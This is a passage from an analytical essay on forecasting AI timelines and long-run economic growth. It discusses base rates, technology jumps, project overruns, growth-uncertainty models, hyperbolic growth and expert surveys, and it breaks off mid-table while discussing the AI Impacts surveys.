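| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, Davidson gave 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight of versions that had assigned a higher probability to AGI before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure was 1% with cautious inputs and 18% with aggressive ones.

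### Adding the failures up to 2026

With N = 300 and one virtual success, 70 failures give an annual chance of 1/(300 + 70) = 0.27%. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

This leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2% in 2020. Almost all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen, since a forecaster with sixteen years left after 70 failures would still get 4.2%. In the researcher-year version, assuming growth has stayed at 11%, the estimate falls from 8% to 5%. Davidson calculated in advance that his overall forecast for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

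Seventy years of failed attempts to build AGI are therefore weak evidence against AGI soon, unless one expected early success. Very low forecasts from this method come mostly from a low first-trial probability, which amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would take centuries.

The calendar-year version has a long tail. As of 2026, the median remaining wait for AGI is 369 years and the 90th percentile is about 3,300 years, because this version treats an AI that can do a week of software work as no closer to AGI than the programs of 1956.

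A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's method, called the method useless because no clear event counts as a "first trial". It is true that research does not consist of separate attempts with equal chances, but a forecaster can choose N without imagining a first trial, by asking how likely success seemed within 50 or 100 years. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, so that its yearly chance starts near zero, rises for decades and then falls. If the chance of success in the first century stays the same, needing two breakthroughs raises his calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and needing 100 raises it to 6.9%. These estimates are close because they assume the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain, and someone who knows that several are missing should give a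 lower number.

### Sudden jumps and the early tail

Forecasters can also look at how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. The research group AI Impacts measured these leaps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridges, explosives and chess programs. It found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many were in trends too irregular to predict the next value, and only 20 were clear departures from the trend. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century of progress. Nuclear weapons advanced energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years, and the first transatlantic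 telegraph cable advanced message speed by about 2,000 years.

In the average trend, clear jumps of more than a century's progress occurred about 0.001 times per year, which is a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar trends because it looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Jumps of at least ten years' progress were more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building (13 of 16), than in trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall purpose (two of six). A leap on one benchmark is therefore less surprising than a leap in the ability to do a whole job.

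This evidence is relevant to the early tail of a timeline forecast but not the late tail, because a jump can only bring a milestone forward. If the jump comes after the milestone, the evidence is relevant to the fast tail of a takeoff forecast.

A 1% chance per decade would add little to the early tail, but it leaves out smaller jumps that could matter because AI now improves so fast. The smallest jumps AI Impacts counted were worth ten years of progress, which is 28 doublings of the time horizon at METR's doubling time of 129 days. The earlier example needed only seven doublings, or 30 months of progress, to reach a work-year. A jump a quarter of the size of the smallest in the study would deliver all seven at once. The study's upper bound doesn't apply to jumps that small, which are probably much more common.

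Some jumps also marked a lasting change in the rate of progress. Superconductors improved by 0.41 degrees a year before a material discovered in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A forecaster who allows for jumps should therefore let some of them raise the later rate of progress. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had no jump of ten years or more, but two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

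### Project overruns and the late tail

The largest body of evidence for the late tail concerns projects that overran. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies, completed between 2002 and 2014. It has both planned and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had planned, but the mean was 1.8 times the plan, and the worst project cost 280 times its plan.

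Above twice the planned cost, a power law fitted the data, and a log-normal fitted significantly worse. The exponent was 2.3 for the density and therefore 1.3, one less, for the chance of exceeding a given overrun. A distribution with this tail has a finite mean but infinite variance. The paper puts 26.5% of observations in the tail, but Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification* that this is a share of the projects that went over budget. Of all 4,677 projects, 495 (11%) cost more than double the plan. The fitted curve implies that about 1.3% of all projects cost more than ten times the plan, and the actual tail beyond that point was heavier than the curve.

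A timeline forecaster needs delays, not costs, and the tail for delays is thinner. For the 962 projects with schedule data, S falls as the power 2.3:

| Among projects that exceed twice the plan | Share that exceed ten times |
|---|---|
| Cost | 12% |
| Schedule | 2.5% |

Suppose one treats the 30-month estimate for a work-year horizon as a project schedule. The fitted power law begins at an overrun of 8%. If the schedule slips by more than that, the chance of taking more than five years is 24%, and the chance of taking more than 12.5 years is 3%. This tail is heavy in the technical sense but much lighter than Ord's, in which a tenth of the probability lies beyond eight times the median.

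The data probably understate overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to leave out cancelled projects, which correspond to "never". Only 29 of the 367 companies they asked provided data, and these were probably better run than average.

The reference class is large, but it may suit AI poorly, because a manager who sets a schedule may be under pressure to promise an early finish, while a forecaster extending a trend has no deadline to meet. The mechanism that Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest, in which one faulty component delays everything that depends on it, applies to AI better. In 5,000 simulated projects of 300 components each, such chain reactions produced a power law even though the initial faults did not follow one. However, the researchers had built in two components with very many connections. A milestone such as TED-AI, which requires almost every kind of intellectual work, seems more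 likely than AC to be delayed by one difficult component.

### Can base rates survive the objections?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, complained that everyone who uses base rates seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind* quotes the complaint and replies that no single class has to be right if the forecaster has enough unrelated ones. That is difficult for AI. Davidson's classes overlap, because a technology that transformed society is usually also one that some field succeeded in building. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim accepts that the choice of base rate is subjective. If it is, a forecaster should at least report how the answer changes with the class.

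A stronger objection is that base rates leave out observed progress. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI was to AGI, and admitted that some people consider it the most important evidence available. He also wrote that his method adds little when one can measure the rate of progress towards a goal. In 2021 there was no agreed measure. METR's time horizon now provides an imperfect one, and for the next few years it should count for much more than any base rate. Suppose the base rate for AGI by 2036 is 5%, and that AI's recent progress is 50 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 50:19, which is a probability of 72%. Doubling the base rate to 10% would raise the result to 85%, a smaller change than the evidence makes.

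The base rate is still somewhat useful if the trend fails. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that current methods reach AGI within a few decades and a 20% chance that they stall, and uses the updated researcher-year base rate for the stalled cases. The 90th percentile of the whole forecast is then the median of the stalled cases, about 190 years away. That is probably too late, because researchers would keep what they had already built. Even so, the late tail depends on both the chance of a stall and the length of the wait after one, and recent progress is direct evidence only about the chance of a stall.

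Nobody can measure the spread of a class from a single case, because the usual formula for variance divides by the number of cases minus one, which is zero. Takeoff has no cases at all. The standard response is to use a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread from other classes, much as Pesaran's method estimates it from past regimes.

Suppose a forecaster finds three reference classes equally relevant, with median waits of 5, 20 and 80 years. Within each class, waits are log-normal with a log-scale spread of 0.7.

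| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three medians on a log scale and keep the spread of one class | 8 years | 20 years | 49 years | 1% |
| Average the three distributions | 3.4 years | 20 years | 117 years | 13% |
| Treat AI as a new class, drawn from the same population as the three | 0.8 years | 20 years | about 480 years | 23% |

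All three methods give the same median. Averaging the medians discards the disagreement between classes, which is most of the uncertainty. Averaging the distributions keeps that disagreement but assumes that AI belongs to one of the three classes. Treating AI as a new class allows for AI being easier or harder than all three, and again uses a Student t distribution because there are only three classes. Economic history could supply a fourth class. The same arithmetic applies to pooling experts instead of classes.

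The extra width shrinks if some classes already fit the record poorly. In one example, Davidson gave equal initial weights to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020 the failures since 1956 had cut the weight on 1/10 to about 7%, which lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. This update removes probability mostly from the early tail. The late tail stays wide because we can't tell from 70 years of failure whether a task takes 300 years or 1,000.

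## What long-run economic growth forecasts contribute

Economists who forecast growth a century ahead also have few cases to learn from, because there is only one world economy and good data cover little more than a century of it. Several groups have still worked out how wide the uncertainty ranges in such forecasts should be. Their results also matter directly to AI forecasters, because AI that could do most human work might raise growth far above its historical range.

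### How little a long series shows

The US has about 270 quarterly growth figures for 1947 to 2014. Someone forecasting average growth over the next 50 years needs to know how much 50-year averages vary, and those 68 years contain only one separate 50-year period. Monthly figures would add detail about recessions but not about slow changes in growth.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, therefore discard the short-run movements. They reduce the series to its mean and 12 weighted averages, whose weights rise and fall over the sample like cosine waves. The slowest wave captures the difference between the start and end of the sample, while the fastest completes six cycles and so captures swings of about 11 years.

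In the simplest version of their method, a slow decade does not make the next one any more likely to be slow. The standard error of average growth over the next h years, estimated from T years of data, is then

s × √(1/T + 1/h)

where s is the long-run standard deviation of yearly growth. Squaring this gives the earlier random-walk variance, K²(τ + τ²/m), divided by τ². With s = 2.6 percentage points and T = 68, the standard error is 0.9 points at 10 years and 0.5 points at 50 years. It never falls below 0.3, because the error in the estimated mean remains.

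If slow growth tends to persist, the forecast interval should be wider. Müller and Watson measure this persistence with a parameter, d. When d is −0.4, faster growth later tends to make up for a slow period. When d is 0, there is no persistence, and when it is 1, the growth rate follows a random walk. Every value from −0.4 to 0.2 fits postwar US growth reasonably well, but the data are about 20 times less likely under values above 0.6 than under d = 0.

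Müller and Watson give all values of d from −0.4 to 1 equal prior weight, update on the data and average the resulting forecasts. The intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but for some kinds of memory a nominal 90% interval would contain the truth only 81% of the time. They therefore also calculate a robust interval, widened until its coverage is at least 90% for every kind of memory in a broader family. These are their 90% intervals for yearly growth in US output per person:

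| Years ahead | Bayesian interval | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 3.7% | the same |
| 25 | 0.7% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% to 2.8% | −0.6% to 2.9% |
| 75 | 0.9% to 2.7% | −0.9% to 3.2% |

The Bayesian interval narrows as the forecast horizon lengthens, while the robust interval widens after 25 years. After 75 years, the Bayesian interval implies incomes between two and seven times their starting level, while the robust interval implies incomes between half and eleven times that level. Nearly all the extra width is on the side of stagnation, because growth was slow in the last years of the data and might stay slow.

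Müller and Watson tested the method on daily financial data, which contain many forecast periods that are long relative to the sample. They used a year of US Treasury bill rates to forecast the average rate over the following six months. The 90% intervals that assumed no memory contained the true average only 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the Bayesian intervals and 85% for the robust ones. Coverage has been better for growth forecasts. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, which covers horizons of up to 50 years, several models' 68% intervals for growth contained the outcome about 68% of the time in the median country, though coverage varied considerably between countries.

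An interval can also be too wide. Applied to US data from 1901 to 1946, which include the Great Depression and two world wars, the no-memory formula gives a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for growth over the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%. Yearly growth became much steadier after the war, and with the postwar value of s the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Nobody could have known in 1946 that growth would become steadier, and many forecasters expected another depression like that of the 1930s.

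### Why 113 countries do not solve the problem

Adding countries seems an obvious way to get more cases. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses data on output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It splits each country's output per person into a global trend and the country's gap from that trend. The gaps typically take centuries to halve, and the growth rate of the global trend can drift.

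These are their 67% intervals for yearly growth in output per person:

| Forecast | Median | 67% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Global trend, 100 years | 1.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% |
| World average, 100 years | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| United States, 50 years | | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| United States, 100 years | | 0.7% to 2.6% |

For world average income, the interval runs from a threefold to a roughly twentyfold increase, with a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside it.

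Pooling data from 113 countries narrows the intervals, but by less than it would if the countries' growth were independent. The average correlation between two countries' 50-year changes in income is 0.59. With that correlation, 113 equally variable series estimate a shared average only as precisely as 113/(1 + 112 × 0.59) = 1.7 independent ones.

The width of a century-long growth forecast depends most on how much the global growth rate drifts, and the data barely constrain that. Müller and colleagues found that their estimate of the drift's size after seeing the data was almost the same as their prior. When they shifted the prior towards less drift, the intervals narrowed and median growth rose. Shifting it towards more drift did the opposite. So even with more than a century of data, their assumption about drift largely determines the width. An AI forecaster with seven years of time-horizon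 data is in a worse position and should say which assumption about drift the forecast uses.

### Adding expert judgement

Experts may know things about the future that past growth does not show, such as the effects of ageing populations. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical model of slow movements in growth. In the survey, 16 economists forecast growth to 2050 and to 2100 for the world, the US, China and three income groups (ScienceBlog, *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*). The questionnaire, as Christensen (2015) presented it, asked experts for five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and a rating of their own expertise.

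The experts' median forecast was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is normal, the 80% interval is 0.7% to 3.5%. The 67% interval in the world forecast from Müller and colleagues' statistical model implies a similar standard deviation, about 1 point. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the experts had seen the same history that the model uses.

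The survey's range of growth rates was wider than the one climate researchers had been using. A climate-economy model using this range gave a more than 35% chance that emissions would exceed the highest standard scenario. But the survey did not ask about growth rates beyond the 90th percentile. Extending the forecast with a normal curve gives a 1 in 240 chance that growth averages over 5% for the whole period, but none of the experts had to state or defend that probability.

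Resources for the Future, a research institute, went further and merged the two kinds of evidence in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021). It needed growth projections to 2300 because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be doing damage then. The US government had been using five scenarios, weighting them equally and assuming that growth would fall linearly to zero by 2300. A National Academies panel had criticized this approach and recommended combining statistics with expert elicitation.

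The institute started from country-level statistical projections and constrained them with a survey of growth experts. An appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* describes how the institute scored the experts before combining their answers, and how it capped the growth paths of individual countries. According to slides by Rennert (2021), the experts' median implied much lower long-run growth than the statistical projections did, so the adjustment lowered them. For population, a panel of demographers improved a statistical model, which gave a median of about 7.5 billion for 2300 and a 95% interval of 2.3 to 25.8 billion.

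A small example shows how such reweighting works. Suppose a statistical model produces 10,000 simulated futures, and the experts disagree with how it distributes them:

| Average growth | Simulated futures | Experts' probability | Weight on each future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 2,000 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 1% to 2.5% | 6,000 | 50% | 0.83 |
| Above 2.5% | 2,000 | 10% | 0.5 |

The weighted futures match the experts' probabilities and keep the statistical model's detail, such as which countries tend to grow together. But reweighting cannot add new futures. If none of the 10,000 has growth above 10%, the reweighted forecast will give such growth no probability, whatever the experts believe. Someone who wants to include an AI boom has to simulate it separately and add it.

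Rennert and colleagues thought history was a reasonable guide to population and economic activity but not to emissions, which depend on technologies and policies outside the historical record. If AI can replace most workers, history is not a reasonable guide to economic growth either, for the same reason.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Economic growth has accelerated over thousands of years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Data that start in 1947 or 1900 leave out nearly all of this acceleration, so choosing a starting date is another case of the reference-class problem.

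In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed a simple equation for it. Let y be the size of the population. Under ordinary exponential growth, its growth rate is a constant s. They made the growth rate s × y^B, with B above zero, so that larger populations grow faster. They reasoned that people copy one another's innovations, and that there is more to copy when there are more people. The solution is a hyperbola:

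y = (sB(t* − t))^(−1/B)

The formula gives an infinite population at time t*. Two thousand years of population estimates put t* at Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

The curve did well for a surprisingly long time. With B = 1, population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The table extends that curve from the actual population in 1960:

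| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth over the past decade, curve | Yearly growth over the past decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.6 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.6 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 12 billion | 7.0 billion | 4.8% | 1.3% |
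| 2020 | 31 billion | 7.9 billion | 9.4% | 1.2% |

In 1990 the population was still within 4% of the curve, but its growth had been slowing for a decade while the curve required it to speed up. Anyone following a superexponential trend in AI should therefore check whether growth is still accelerating, because the level can stay close to the trend for years after the mechanism behind it has stopped working.

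The curve had to fail by the date t*. The fit was evidence that a feedback between size and growth had operated for a long time, but it gave no information about when the feedback would end, or whether it would end in a gentle slowdown or a collapse. The feedback ended when richer people had fewer children, and more output stopped producing more people.

Other formulas also produce accelerating growth without output reaching infinity on a fixed date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) mentions a model by Ronald Lee in which the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at every date. It also describes Robin Hanson's model, which treats history as a series of exponential stages and suggests that output in the next one will double in days.

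Roodman's own model replaces the fixed explosion date with a probability distribution. It applies roughly this equation to gross world product, the total output of the world economy:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

Here δ stands for growth or decay that doesn't depend on size. The shocks arrive continuously, so the recorded past is one of many histories that could have happened. In another, an epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Using estimates back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman found B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 10^(−69).

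That last number is a probability calculated on the assumption that the equation will always hold. Someone who gives the equation a 5% chance of continuing to hold should infer about a 5% chance of explosion from it, whether the exponent is −69 or −6. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a hint that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

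The equation seems to have been failing already when Roodman fitted it. Without δ and the shocks, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years left until the explosion), so an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%. The model's ranges also look too wide for most of history. Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their predicted distributions, where a calibrated model would put only a fifth of them. This may be because the reconstructed figures for ancient output are smoother than actual output was.

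A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay presenting the model, objected that the explosion follows directly from the assumption that growth rises with size, so the statistics add little. The objection is largely right about the explosion itself, although the data could have produced a B near zero and did not. Roodman responds to the general worry by arguing that steady growth is also an assumption. Standard growth models produce it only when economists build in a constant growth rate, and he knows of no simple theory for why US output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth is the usual explanation, but in the US it fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7% over the same period. Forecasts of explosive growth and of steady growth therefore both depend on a past pattern that might not continue.

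AI could restore the broken feedback, because output can buy computing power, and computing power can run AI researchers without more births. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which improvements arrive at random, but more often as AI gets better. Even if a forecaster knows every parameter, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time doesn't shrink as the explosion approaches. A standard deviation of 50% means five years when ten years remain, and six months when one year remains. In this model, the feedback is strong enough only if the returns parameter r exceeds 1. The paper presents its dates as illustrations, not forecasts of AI.

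### What economists expect from capable AI

One can also ask people directly what AI would do to growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name.

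Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. The economists' average probabilities were 39%, 47% and 14%.

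Respondents also forecast US growth, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in total output for 2045 to 2049. The ranges run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
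| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The typical economist thinks that AI better than people at most work would add about one percentage point to growth. Economists explained their overall forecasts by citing slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the gradual effects of earlier technologies. Their modest growth forecasts are therefore no evidence that they expect AI to arrive late, and on average they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. If they are right about AI's effects, several years of ordinary growth would be weak evidence that capable AI had not arrived.

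The way Karger and colleagues combined the answers affects the tail. For 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress, the medians of the economists' 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval of 1.2% to 5.5%. Averaging their whole distributions, as in the reference-class example, raises the upper end to 6.4%. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when averaging, and the AI experts' 90th percentile was at the cap. The pooled figures therefore don't show how far above 10% those experts' tail extends, although some of them forecast growth well above 10%.

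The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues were able to test this because each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast under it. They found that long-run forecasts differed mostly because respondents disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

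The arithmetic makes this plausible. If two people both think rapid progress adds one point to growth but give it probabilities of 10% and 30%, their expected growth differs by only 0.2 points. If they both give it 20% but think it adds half a point and eight points, the difference is 1.5 points. However, the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two respondents might agree about 2030 and still expect very different AI in 2050, and the analysis would attribute the resulting gap to economic effects. The rapid scenario also covers everything from AI slightly better than people to superintelligence. The finding therefore probably understates how much beliefs about capability matter to forecasts for 2050.

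The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a more recent survey with forecasts from June and July 2026, has a fatter upper tail. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These figures are close to the AI experts' forecasts for the US in the Chicago study, so the difference from the economists' forecasts may be due more to who was surveyed than to a change in views.

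### A regime that is missing from the data

A forecast that allows for an AI boom is a mixture of two distributions, one for ordinary growth and one for growth after AI transforms the economy, with a weight w on the second. Müller and colleagues' intervals describe ordinary growth, including its slow drift. Müller and colleagues assume that no single shock dominates the long-run average, but an AI boom would dominate it. Growth data since 1900 also can't be used to estimate w, because AI able to replace most workers did not exist in that period. The data are equally likely whether w is 1% or 10%.

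The choice of w greatly affects the average but hardly affects the median. If ordinary growth is 2% a year and growth after an AI transformation is 10%, incomes rise 2.7-fold over 50 years in the ordinary case and 117-fold in the other. Raising w from 1% to 10% then raises the average increase from 3.8-fold to 14-fold, while the median stays at 2.7-fold.

Roodman's longer record does include great accelerations, so it is a reason not to set w to zero. It can't measure w, because the accelerations were few and the feedback behind them ran through population. Surveys can at least divide the question into the chance of very capable AI and its effect on growth. The economists in the Chicago study gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and the newer panel gave growth of at least 10% a one-in-ten chance if it happens. Karger and colleagues also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance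 of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. That figure has a later date and a different condition, but it can stand in for a believer in large effects:

| Chance of rapid AI progress | 10% chance of a boom if rapid | 50% chance of a boom if rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |

Every growth figure published so far is compatible with all four results, which leave out booms after slower progress. Evidence about AI itself, such as METR's measurements, can help a forecaster choose between the rows. Choosing between the columns requires evidence about what happens when AI takes over whole jobs, and there will be little such evidence until AI does so.

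## How expert judgement sets the spread

Growth data can't show what happens once AI takes over whole jobs, so forecasters have to use judgement. They also use judgement to choose a drift, a reference class or the chance of a slowdown. The width of a forecast therefore depends on how well people express their uncertainty and how analysts combine conflicting answers.

### How often one person's range is right

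The best evidence on experts' intervals comes from finance. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, used a quarterly survey that asked chief financial officers for the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year. In more than 13,000 answers over about ten years, the 80% interval between those percentiles contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

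If forecast errors are roughly normal, an interval with 36% coverage extends 0.47 standard deviations either side of the centre, and one with 80% coverage extends 1.28. The executives' intervals would therefore have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach 80% coverage. That multiple is less certain than it would be with 13,000 independent answers, because the executives were all forecasting the same few dozen overlapping years. Those years included the crash of 2008, which could have made thousands of them look overconfident at once.

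Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman avoided this problem in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) by asking about many unrelated facts, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People's ranges were still too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be for good calibration. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval shrunk to 40% of its proper width contains the answer 39% of the time, which is close to the executives' result.

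Soll and Klayman also found that people were less overconfident when they gave the two ends of a range as separate judgements than when they gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Asking for a median as well reduced overconfidence further. One explanation is that people search their memory again for each question, so they find reasons for a high answer as well as a low one. An interviewer who wants someone's 80% interval for an AI milestone should therefore ask for the early date, the median and the late date one at a time.

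It is harder to say how much to widen an interval a forecaster has already given. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of 8 years, with an 80% interval of 4 to 16. Making the interval 2.7 times as wide on a log scale turns each factor of 2 into a factor of 6.5, so the interval becomes 1.2 to 52 years. That correction is right only if the forecaster is as overconfident as the finance chiefs. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are much better calibrated. AI forecasters get quick feedback only on near-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores.

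### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, one of the authors of *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, developed a way to measure each expert's overconfidence and allow for it. He set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It works as follows:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantity of interest and for ten or more test questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
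2. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true values fall in them with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst finds the actual shares s and calculates I = Σ s × ln(s/p), which is zero for a perfect match.
3. With N test questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
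4. An information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the range of everybody's answers.
5. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, and their misses fall evenly above and below their ranges. The information scores here are assumed, and the most overconfident expert gives the narrowest ranges.

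| True values outside the expert's 90% interval | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight, without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.02% |

Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few. Narrow ranges therefore help an expert only if the true values usually fall inside them.

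Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, the resulting forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. They scored higher because they were about twice as informative, though they were somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who mainly fears a range that is too narrow might reasonably prefer equal weights.

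Experts could be tested on many questions about AI over the next year or two, but nobody knows whether skill at those carries over to forecasting dates decades away. The questions are also related, so if AI improves faster than an expert expected, many answers will fall in the same bin. Cooke's test treats the questions as independent and would count that one mistake many times.

### The AI Impacts surveys

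The largest surveys of AI timelines weight all respondents equally. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take the 2023 survey, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation did not mention risk, and payments and reminders encouraged people with no strong interest in the subject to answer.

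The survey asked about two milestones. One is the date when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is the date when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The survey also varied the form of the question at random. Half the respondents answered fixed-probability questions, giving the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having arrived. The other half answered fixed-year questions, giving the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years. The median answers come from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data:

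| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The wait for a 50% chance that all tasks are automated is 40 years in the fixed-year format and 20 in the other. The wait for a 10% chance is also twice as long, at 10 years rather than 5. The fixed-year format therefore widens the gap between the 10th percentile and the median from 15 years to 30, though the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile stays at 4. Researchers were randomly assigned to a format, which rules out differing views between the two groups as the cause.

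The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time that economic deployment takes, but the survey defines the occupations milestone only by when machines could be built to do the work. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. Respondents given the occupations version had to forecast the automation of several specific jobs before giving a date for all occupations, which may have made them think of more obstacles. Later writers who cite the survey mostly leave this gap out. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers citing it and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. All seven gave the earlier date, for tasks, and only one also gave the date for occupations.

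AI Impacts produces its headline forecast by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and combining the curves from both formats. It then averages everyone's probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. Adamczewski repeated this calculation and compared it with a method that uses the median probability instead of the average and treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question.

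| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
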